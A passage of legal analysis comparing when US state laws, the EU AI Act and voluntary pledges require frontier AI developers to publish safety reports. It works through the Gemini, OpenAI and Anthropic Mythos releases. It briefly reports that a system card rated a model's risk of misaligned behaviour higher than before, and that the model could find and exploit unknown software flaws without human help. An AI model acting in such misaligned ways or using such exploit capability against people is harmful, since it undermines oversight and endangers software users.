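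Illinois requires the four summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". As in the other states, a developer may put them in a system card, but the provision allowing this covers only the report's contents, so the summaries must still be machine-readable. The act does not define that term. An ordinary web page or structured data file would probably qualify, but a scanned image would not.

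The act sets no general territorial limit. Only its registration rule refers to models that someone develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part in this State". As worded, the act's duty to publish a report therefore has the same territorial reach as California's.

Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York do not require them. The audit must examine compliance with the whole section that contains the transparency duty, so from 2028 auditors will have to check when a large developer first deployed each model and whether the report was ready. The auditor may examine unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

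A future federal law could remove more of the duties in Illinois than in California or New York. All three acts let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of state rules, but in California and New York this applies only to reporting safety incidents. In Illinois, a developer that meets the designated standard counts as complying with the whole act, which would include the transparency report. The federal standard would first have to require incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

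### Complying with all three

The states differ less in what triggers the report than in the rules around it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Access that does not count as deployment | For developing or evaluating the model | For developing or evaluating the model | For researching, developing or evaluating the model |
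| Required link to the state | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly there | None stated for the report |
| Format of risk summaries | Not specified | Not specified | Machine-readable |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least yearly |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a missing report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

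For the transparency report, the laws are closer to the de facto national standard that Davis Wright Tremaine sees than to the emerging patchwork that Levi and colleagues describe. A large developer can satisfy all three states with one document if it publishes the document on its website before any third party, anywhere, gets access mainly for something other than developing or evaluating the model. The document must include all eleven items that California lists, with the summaries in a machine-readable format. The wider exclusion in Illinois does not help this developer, because access for research on the model may already count as deployment in the other two states.

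Companies that only use or host other companies' models do not have to produce these reports. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in New York, a firm that builds an application on someone else's API is not a frontier developer. The rule is less clear for a company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it. The California and New York definitions depend on how much computing power the company itself "has used, or intends to use" to train the model, so light fine-tuning should not make it a frontier developer. The Illinois definition omits those words and covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model using enough computing power, and a model's total includes the original training run. A company that fine-tunes and redistributes a very large open model could therefore face a dispute in Illinois that it would probably avoid in California or New York.

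From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois prohibit a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly within the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. A large developer that trains a frontier model in either state must therefore file even if no outsider has access to the model. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but contains nothing about the safety of its models. New York has already opened its registration portal, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In both states, a developer can be penalized $1,000 for each day its statement is missing.

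## Voluntary pledges and releases labelled preview or experimental

In March 2025, Google opened its most capable model to the public without a safety document and explained that the release was "experimental". None of the laws described so far applied then, and the promises critics accused Google of breaking were voluntary. The dispute still matters now that laws apply, because developers continue to launch models as previews, and some may expect the label to postpone a legal duty as well.

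### What the companies promised

In the White House commitments of July 2023, Google and the other signatories agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The full text appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. Each report should describe the company's safety evaluations, the limitations that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A model was within scope if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models it had to surpass.

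More companies joined in September 2023, under a different scope clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers a new model only if it is more powerful than the company's previous best. A company that trails its competitors would therefore have to report on each new best model, whereas under the July text it would not have to report until it overtook the whole industry.

Neither version defines "release", "public" or "significant", or says when a report must be published. A report "for" a release could therefore come out on the same day or a month later. Two passages support prompt publication, though neither sets a deadline. The adversarial testing is meant to establish the model's "fitness for deployment", which a company has to judge before it gives people access. The companies also acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of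 the systems they use, and users cannot learn these from an unpublished report.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which Google and OpenAI also signed, have the same gap. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires companies to assess a frontier model's risks at several stages, including "before deploying" it. They must also provide "public transparency" about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Commitment VIII requires them to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Separately, the companies affirmed that they would follow existing best practices, including public reporting on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

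The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but it does not define "deploy". Each company had to publish its general safety framework by the next summit, in France, but the text sets no date for reporting on an individual model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with the label "Experimental". Anyone could use it free of charge from that day, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. In the Gemini app, however, only subscribers had access at first, for $19.99 a month in the US. Google opened the model to all users of the app on 29 March, the news site 9to5Google reported. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out within days that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

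On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On 3 April the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the model an "experimental" release, as quoted by PauseAI. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a company that describes a card as forthcoming accepts that the model needs one, but the head of product implied that the duty to publish had not yet arisen.

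Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after it launched the model. By then the company was calling the model a "Preview". In the card, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series reached general availability.

| Date in 2025 | Label | What the public could read about safety |
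|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | Nothing |
| 29 March | Experimental, now open to all users of the Gemini app | Nothing |
| 16 April | Preview | A six-page model card |
| 28 April | Preview | An updated card that mentions unnamed outside testers |
| 9 May | Preview, for a newer version | An updated card with results of dangerous-capability tests |
| June | None (general availability) | A longer report, late in the month |

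Google changed the labels on Gemini 2.5 Pro without changing the model. A footnote in the 9 May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that the model previously called "Preview" would now be called "Experimental (03-25)", because "Preview" had come to mean a newer version. The April card had therefore described the March release. Google had tied its fullest safety report to general availability, but when the model reached that stage in June, the stable version had "no changes" from the last preview, as 9to5Google (2025) reported, and the Gemini app only dropped the word "preview".

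The 9 May card contained information that users might have wanted in March. Google reported that the model had not reached any of the capability levels at which it could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. But it had reached an early-warning threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, and Google was preparing to test models more often and speed up its safeguards. Google also disclosed that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels.

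### The accusation and Google's reply

Critics argued that Google had broken its White House pledge by releasing the model publicly without publishing a report. They said the pledge covered the model because Google had advertised it as the leader on common benchmarks, which made it more powerful than the industry's best. They considered the release public because anyone could use the model. Nolan and Kahn add that Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, which calls for public reporting in similarly general terms.

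The late card also made some critics doubt the testing itself. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested on X that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, or might have decided to withhold the results until the model was open to all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The card's statement about Gemini 2.0 partly supports the first explanation, at least for dangerous capabilities, because it shows that Google drew on tests of an older model. But Google said it had also tested the new model before release, and its promise to publish a technical report only after general availability fits the second explanation better.

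Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". It has a defence on timing, because the pledges set no date for publishing a report, so publishing one three weeks late does not break them. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence. Neither pledge exempts experimental releases, and a model that anyone could use, and that Google had promoted as its best, is hard to describe as anything other than a public release.

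PauseAI's accusation is narrower than its title suggests. The group accuses Google of violating only "the spirit" of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, which requires testing but not a published card. It uses the word "explicitly" only for the duty to explain the role of outsiders, because Google would not tell reporters whether government institutes had tested the model.

The dispute returned in August, when 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 29 August 2025). The explanation that Commitment VIII requires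 came late, five months after the launch, but that commitment has no deadline either.

The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, and to name the outside testers for each release. Under their definition, deployment would have occurred on 25 March, regardless of the label. The definition would still be looser than California's, because a developer could let hundreds of business customers use a model before the public got access without that counting as deployment.

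### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

Two OpenAI releases in the first months of 2025 also lacked a safety document at launch, but OpenAI did not rely on an experimental label for either. One was Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports on what it finds. According to Nolan and Kahn, OpenAI published its system card weeks after launch. OpenAI had already given the publication Transformer some information about the safety testing on request, so it could have shared some material earlier. Neither Transformer nor Nolan and Kahn quote a reason for the delay.

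OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published on 7 February ahead of the Paris summit, that it "remains committed" to the pledges from earlier summits. As with Gemini, the late card does not clearly contradict that statement, because the Seoul text sets no publication deadline.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a safety report for it, because it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan explain that the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI's argument concerns which models need a report, whereas Google's concerned which act makes a report due.

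OpenAI's reason fit the wording of the July 2023 pledge better than Google's did. The pledge covers only models more powerful than the industry's best, and a model weaker than others from the same company hardly qualifies. The weakness is in the pledge's scope clause. OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would have blocked its release. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the more capable model had crossed that level.

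| Release in 2025 | What OpenAI or Google did | Reason given | Does the pledges' wording support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published a card after 22 days | The release was experimental | No, though no deadline applied |
| Deep Research | Published a card after some weeks | None reported | No reason needed, as no deadline applied |
| GPT-4.1 | Published no safety report | It was not a frontier model | Largely, because of the scope clause |

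Under today's laws, GPT-4.1's benchmark results would not determine whether it needed safety documents, because the laws set their thresholds by training compute. A model above the threshold needs its documents even if a dozen others outperform it. This approach can also favour developers, since a small model that outperforms every larger one would have been covered by the White House pledge but needs no report in California.

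### A free public preview under today's laws

The White House pledges were supposed to last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. It is not obvious that the state laws have replaced the pledges, although a company might now argue that they have. A White House report should discuss fairness and bias, which a California transparency report need not do. For a new preview, however, the practical question is what the laws require.

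Suppose a developer lets anyone use a model for free and labels it an "experimental preview". The model comes from a new pre-training run of more than 10^26 operations, and people in the EU and California can use it immediately.

In the EU, a developer almost certainly places a model on the market on the day it opens a preview. People are using the model, free supply counts, and a preview that attracts users to the company's paid products is part of its business. The later move to general availability is not a first supply, so it does not create a second placement date.

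A developer that disagreed would probably compare its preview to the pre-production units that the EU's older product rules exempt. The comparison fails for a model that millions of people use to write letters and computer programs, even if the developer reads their complaints. The Act's research exclusions do not help the developer either, since they end once the model is on the market.

Some doubt remains because neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines mention previews. But the guidelines list chatbots and APIs, the two most common forms of preview, and make no exception for unfinished models. A developer would need to persuade the Court of Justice to add one.

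Members of the public are third parties, so in California the report is also due when the preview opens, unless the developer gave them access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Companies do learn from previews, and a developer could produce internal plans that describe the launch as a way to collect feedback. The preview label is some evidence of what the developer intended.

A preview label would not be strong evidence that a typical launch was primarily for evaluation. A developer that advertises its preview as the best model available, offers it to paying subscribers and builds it into its main app is trying to win customers. Google did all of this with Gemini 2.5 Pro within a week. If collecting feedback from ordinary users were enough to make evaluation the primary purpose, developers could avoid the transparency report for almost any launch, and a court is unlikely to accept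 that reading. The same is true in New York. Illinois also excludes access for researching the model, so a company there might prefer the label "research preview", but it would still have to show that research on the model was the main reason for opening it to everyone.

| Feature of the preview | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer labels the model unfinished | No effect on the date | Weak evidence of the developer's purpose |
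| Access is free | No effect, if the activity is commercial | No effect |
| Anyone can use the model | Supply for use | Third parties have access for use |
| The developer collects feedback | No effect, unless the access is really product testing | Matters only if evaluation is the primary purpose |
| General availability follows, with no change to the model | No new first supply | No new report |

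If these laws had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the model had exceeded California's threshold, Google would have owed its report on 25 March. Its model card of 16 April would have been late, and also incomplete, because a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and Google had postponed its report on dangerous capabilities. But California prescribes no particular tests, so Google could perhaps have complied with a few paragraphs explaining that it relied partly on its results for Gemini 2.0. Such a report would have been thin, but readers would have had that information in March instead of May.

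The EU rules alone would not have satisfied the critics, because Google could have met its AI Act deadline without publishing anything about the model's safety.

### Tests that need room

Besides the need to let evaluators finish their work, there are good reasons to let some outsiders use a model before its documents are ready. A developer that had to publish a report before each small trial would have a reason to run fewer trials or to use only its own staff. It would also have to announce products it might later abandon. And a trial may reveal a fault serious enough that the developer changes the model, which would make the first report out of date almost immediately.

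These reasons apply to people who use a model to test it. Google already separates such testers from the public in its product announcements. In its *Gemini 2.5* post, Google planned to give one feature to "trusted testers" for feedback before making it widely available. It also offered a new version of a smaller model "for preview" in the Gemini app "for everyone". A rule could therefore exempt the testers without exempting the preview.

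Developers have a good reason to hold large public previews, because some faults appear only when very many people use a model in ways its developer did not foresee. This does not explain why participants should have less information than later customers. If a developer expects its preview to behave worse than the finished product, participants need a list of known limits more than later customers do.

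A developer can publish an imperfect card early and revise it later. Google revised its Gemini 2.5 Pro card as the model changed, and the 9 May edition covers two versions. For the newer version, Google repeated part of its cybersecurity testing and relied on the earlier results for biological weapons, AI research and deception. When a version differs little from the last, updating the card takes far less work than writing a new one. The tests take much more work, but Google has to run many of them before a launch anyway if it follows its own safety policy.

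### Current promises and the launch of Gemini 4 Argon

That policy has become clearer about previews since 2025, at least on testing. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, the company assesses a new frontier model for critical capabilities before its "first external deployment", meaning its first release to anyone outside Google. A public release therefore counts even if it is labelled experimental. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. This exception is close to the exemption for real tests described above, but it concerns the assessment itself and leaves the decision to Google.

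The framework is much less definite about publication. Google aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but the section on disclosures gives no date for a public model card. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, a page on the company's website, refers readers to safety reports for full results and model cards for summaries, but gives no date for either. Opening a preview three weeks before publishing its model card would not breach the framework, though it would breach the laws where they apply.

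OpenAI's promise comes closer to setting a date. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to publishing details of its risk assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers models that OpenAI has "deployed externally", as well as some internal uses, and makes no exception for previews. But it does not define "launches" either. Most readers would assume that a model has launched once the public can use it, and OpenAI could remove the remaining doubt by adding "including as a preview".

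Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026 went differently from that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 30 September the company announced that it was showing the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). For about two weeks, only members of Google's Fairwind Program had access (Punto Informatico, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google then opened the model to paying subscribers of the Gemini app and to developers.

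Google described its safety work publicly in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) on 13 October, the day of the wider release. It also produced a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), is dated October 2026 and has sections on independent external testing, which the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card omitted.

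Subscribers could therefore read about Argon's safety on the day they got access, whereas users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had waited three weeks. The partners are a harder case because they got access two weeks before the account of 13 October. If Argon exceeds California's compute threshold, the date its report fell due depends on why Google gave them access. The exclusion for evaluation would cover partners who were mainly looking for faults in the model, but not those mainly using it to find flaws in their own software.

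## Access limited to an API, selected partners, stages or countries

A developer that hosts its own model decides who gets access, in which countries and in what order, and it can switch the model off without ever having handed over the weights. This control allowed Google to open two of its Gemini 4 models to cybersecurity partners about two weeks before other customers. Limiting which customers get access can sometimes postpone documentation duties, and limiting the countries often does, but keeping the weights does not postpone any of them.

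### Access only through an API

The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when customers in the Union can first access it through an API. California's definition of "deploy", in the text in AGORA, leads to the same date because it covers "use". A developer that opens an API in both places on 1 May must have its documents ready that day, even if nobody else ever holds a copy of the model.

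Many developers also sell access through cloud companies, which can make the safety documents fall due slightly earlier. A developer that copies its model to a cloud company's servers, so that the cloud company can offer it to customers, has given the model to a third party. In the EU, it has arguably also supplied the model "for distribution". Read literally, both laws could treat this handover as the trigger, and it may come days or weeks before the first customer logs in. The developer could reply that the cloud company is only its contractor until sales begin.

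API access also affects who is responsible for a modified model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without seeing the weights. According to the European Commission, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original developer modified the model. If the developer did, the fine-tuned version is part of the existing model's lifecycle, and its launch does not set a new due date for safety documents.

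### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, and restricted its use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations without naming them.

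| Date in 2026 | Change in access | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | No system card yet |
| Probably March | Many partners start using the model | No system card yet |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | An announcement, a system card and a separate update on the risk of misaligned behaviour |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more organisations | An announcement |
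| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, goes on general release | A launch post that describes its safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for all customers | A statement on the US government order behind the shutdown |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gets Mythos 5 | |

The system card is more than 240 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not making generally available. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but rated the risk from misaligned behaviour higher than for its earlier models.

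Anthropic did not use the word "release" consistently. In a footnote to the card it wrote that "the model has not been released", but elsewhere it described a decision to release the model to a small number of partners. If Mythos Preview had not been released, Anthropic had no "release date" to give in a Californian transparency report in April. If giving partners access counted as a release, that date had probably already passed.

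### Use or evaluation under California's law

SB 53 applies if Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic seems to have assumed that it applies, because the card covers tests under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with that law.

Access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment. This exclusion clearly covers the government bodies and other outside groups that tested Mythos Preview for dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic describes in the card separately from the partners. The partners used the model to search their own code for flaws, in a project that Anthropic presented as an attempt "to put these capabilities to work for defensive purposes". Many later used it to write patches and to check new software before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These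 uses were all work on the partners' software rather than on the model.

Anthropic has an argument for the exclusion. Its project page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, described the access as a "gated research preview". Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. One purpose of the access was plainly to find out how defenders would use such a model.

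This seems unlikely to be the primary purpose, though. Once the credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In October it moved the project's members into one tier of a larger access programme for security professionals. A company that pays for a model to secure its own products is a customer, even if it reports back to the developer.

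Under California's definition, Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview when the first partner began using it for defensive work. This happened before 7 April, since many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks", according to the announcement. Anthropic's own staff had only had the model for six weeks by 7 April, so the partners probably started in March. The system card was on time for any organisation that got access on 7 April and several weeks late for the earlier ones, unless those earlier weeks were mainly a trial of the model.

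Anthropic had a reasonable case for not disclosing the model in March, because a public report would have alerted attackers to it before defenders had patched anything. SB 53 lets a developer redact such information but not postpone the whole report. Legally, the safest course would have been to publish a short, heavily redacted report on the day the first partner got access.

The other two state laws would probably have led to the same result if they had been in force. JPMorganChase has its headquarters in New York City, so its use of the model would have met New York's territorial condition. Illinois also excludes access for "researching" a model, but the partners were researching flaws in their own software.

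### A few chosen firms and the EU market

Under the AI Act, supplying a few chosen firms can count as "making available on the market", because the definition sets no minimum number of customers. Free supply also counts, so Anthropic's free credits make no difference. If Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview on the same terms to eleven German companies, it would almost certainly have placed the model on the EU market.

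*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by lawyers at the firm CMS, is more favourable to Anthropic. The lawyers doubt that the EU had any remit over the model at the time. If Anthropic needed a further defence, they think it could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. They acknowledge that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but think Project Glasswing probably was not that kind of testing.

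The definition of real-world testing in Article 3(57) of the Act gives the lawyers some support. It covers temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check whether the system complies with the Act. Anthropic's partners were not checking Mythos Preview's compliance.

But if the partners were not testing the model, the exclusion for testing does not help Anthropic either. They were using it in real conditions, in the ordinary sense of the words, and by June had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The exclusion also ends once a model is placed on the market, so Anthropic cannot use it to show that supplying the partners was not a placing on the market. Mythos Preview is hard to describe as an unfinished prototype, since Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the card on what it called the model's final snapshot.

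The lawyers' doubt about the EU's remit is the better defence, because it depends on where the partners were. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes the launch partners as American. Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) reports that European banks, software companies and governments still could not test their defences with the model on 12 May. According to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*, no organisation in Europe had been given access until June, except in the UK, which is not in the EU.

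This evidence does not quite rule out an earlier supply. Anthropic did not name the 40 additional organisations, and several of the launch partners employ engineers in EU countries. A partner's staff in Dublin, for example, may have used Mythos Preview through the company's account, even though Anthropic's contract was with an American company. Whether such use would make Anthropic a supplier on the Union market depends partly on the Commission's rules for models that customers bring in from abroad.

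The Act also applies where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Lawyers at CMS find it unclear whether this would cover a model that is blocked in Europe if someone used it to hack software there. The same could be asked about a partner that uses the model in Texas to patch software that Europeans run. But this provision concerns the output of AI systems, whereas the documentation duties in Article 53 depend on placing a model on the market, so using a model's output in Europe does not by itself make those documents due.

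### Europe gets access

The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries. CPO Magazine names several that confirmed they were taking part, including NATO, which has its headquarters in Brussels. If NATO's staff there started using Mythos Preview for their own security work, that was probably a supply in the Union. Any such supply did not necessarily begin on 2 June, when the expansion was announced, because each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

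ENISA's participation is a weaker candidate for the first supply. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described the agency as the first EU body due to get Mythos. The agency got access only in September, to Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A public agency that tests a model for its risks is also much closer to an evaluator than to a customer.

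The release of Fable 5 on 9 June is much easier to date. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as a commercial model that hundreds of millions of people had received. If EU customers were among them, Anthropic had placed Fable 5 on the EU market by 12 June.

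Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, but this did not cancel a duty that had already fallen due. The duties under the AI Act and SB 53 depend on access having begun, whether or not it continues. A developer that restores a withdrawn model unchanged makes no new first supply and owes no new transparency report.

The order also shows that limiting access by nationality is different from limiting it by place. A model available only to Americans could still reach the EU market if an American used it in Berlin, and it would be closed to a French citizen in Chicago, who is outside the EU market anyway.

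Fable 5 could also affect the date for Mythos Preview. The Commission treats everything that a developer makes from one large pre-training run as one model. If the two came from the same run, Anthropic had to document the shared model by the date the first of them was supplied in the Union. The public might not have noticed if it had failed to do so, because most of the EU documentation is confidential.

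### What Commission officials said about their powers

EU officials did not claim in the spring that Mythos Preview was already on the market. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said only that the Commission was examining possible implications under EU law. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because the model was not on the market, The Decoder reported.

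The Commission could not yet fine anyone over a general-purpose model, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, said that from 2 August Anthropic would have to be under her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU. According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, she hoped that Anthropic would have followed the Code of Practice if and when it released Mythos to the general public. Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if it needed it.

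Sioli's remark could suggest that the duties begin with a release to the general public. The Act's trigger can come much earlier, because supplying a single firm can be enough. She was answering questions about access to a powerful model, not interpreting Article 3, so her remark carries little weight against the guidelines. A company that wants to delay could still quote it.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. Schaefer noted that, as of 12 May, it had not designated Mythos. Lawyers at CMS thought the Commission could do so even without having evaluated the model, but expected it to be cautious. Designation would have put Mythos in the stricter class of models, but would not have settled whether Anthropic had supplied it in the Union.

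The Commission had its powers by August, and ENISA had access a few weeks later. The Next Web reported that the Commission had not said whether the agreement resulted from pressure. The episode therefore left no ruling on whether giving partners restricted access to a model counts as placing it on the market.

### Withholding a model from Europe

A developer can postpone the EU date for as long as it keeps its model out of the EU. A company that opens its API in the United States in April and in the EU in October places the model on the EU market in October. The delay doesn't change the California date, because access by a third party anywhere counts there.

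The developer may not control when the model reaches the Union, because a customer can bring it there. Under paragraphs 57 to 59 of the European Commission's guidelines, if the first customer to get the model is on the Union market, the model is placed on the market at that point and its developer is the provider. If the first customer is elsewhere, the model counts as placed on the market once that customer builds it into an AI system and sells the system or puts it into service in the Union.

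The developer normally remains the provider in that case and must have the documentation ready. The customer that brought the model in becomes the provider instead only if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its integration into systems meant for the Union. The law firm Freshfields reads the paragraphs the same way.

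Suppose an American developer gives a Canadian software company access to a new model in April, when no one in the EU has it. The Canadian company may launch an app in the EU in July using the model.

| Developer's contract | What the Canadian company does | When the model is placed on the EU market | Who must document it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the EU | Launches the app in the EU | July | The developer |
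| Clearly bars all EU use, including in products | Launches the app in the EU anyway | July | The Canadian company |
| Bars the company's own use in the EU but not its products | Launches the app in the EU | July | Probably the developer |
| Does not mention the EU | Sells the app only in Canada | Not yet | No one |

If the contract does not mention the EU, the developer's deadline depends on when another company launches. The developer must also appoint a representative in the Union before the launch, but may learn of the launch only afterwards. A careful developer would either finish its documents before giving any software company access or exclude the EU in every contract.

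If a developer's contract excludes the EU and a Canadian customer releases an app there anyway, the duty to document the model shifts to the customer, which can hardly fulfil it. The customer does not know how the developer trained the model, what data it used or how much energy the training consumed, and the developer has no duty to tell it. The Commission could fine the customer or make it withdraw the app, but Europeans might already have used a model that nobody had documented for the EU. This is the weakest part of the Commission's approach, though the alternative would be to hold developers responsible for customers who break their contracts.

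The Commission does not explain what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. A contract clause that explicitly forbids EU use would probably be enough, especially if the developer also blocks requests from European addresses. Leaving Europe off a price list would not be enough. The outcome is less certain if a developer has such a clause but can see from its own records that a customer's European users are sending millions of requests. At some point the developer is knowingly supplying the model for use in the Union, and a court might well disregard the clause.

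These rules also apply to a company's own tools, because a company can put an AI system into service for its own use. If a Glasswing partner had built Mythos Preview into a code-scanning tool and let its engineers in Ireland use the tool in May, the model might have reached the EU market that month. Anthropic would have been the provider unless its terms had clearly excluded the EU.

A developer could challenge the whole approach in court. Article 3(10) refers to supply on the Union market, and a developer that sold only to a company in Canada can argue that it supplied nothing on that market. The Commission says all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply with the Act, but that is more a policy reason than an interpretation of the definition.

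### Staged rollouts and Gemini 4 Carbon

When a developer opens access to a model in stages, the first stage that meets a law's definition sets the date under that law. Later stages don't affect the date unless the model changes. The size of a stage is irrelevant, so a company that turns on a new model for 1% of its app's users has given third parties access on that day. The table shows whether each stage would set the date if no earlier stage had done so.

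| Stage | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers look for faults in the model | No | Probably not |
| Chosen partners outside the EU use it in their own work | Yes | No, unless one of them brings it into the EU |
| Chosen partners in the EU use it in their own work | Yes | Yes |
| 1% of an app's users, all outside the EU, get access | Yes | No |
| The API opens to customers in the EU | Yes | Yes |
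| The developer declares the unchanged model generally available | No | No |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released two weeks after Argon, went through several of these stages. Google announced it as its strongest model on 28 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). At first, only a subset of cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind Program got access while the company continued to test safeguards, according to Khaleej Times (2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus*). On 10 November, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription starting at $100 a month in the US, and Google's search engine offered the model only in supported countries (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

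On 28 October the public could read Carbon's scores on two security tests. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reproduces a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that gives scores of 88.2% for finding security flaws and 54.8% for exploiting them. Pichai also wrote that Google had strengthened its safeguards. Neither The Indian Express nor Khaleej Times mentions a model card, so it is uncertain whether Google published one that day. Benchmark scores and a sentence about safeguards would not amount to the risk summaries that SB 53 requires of a large developer.

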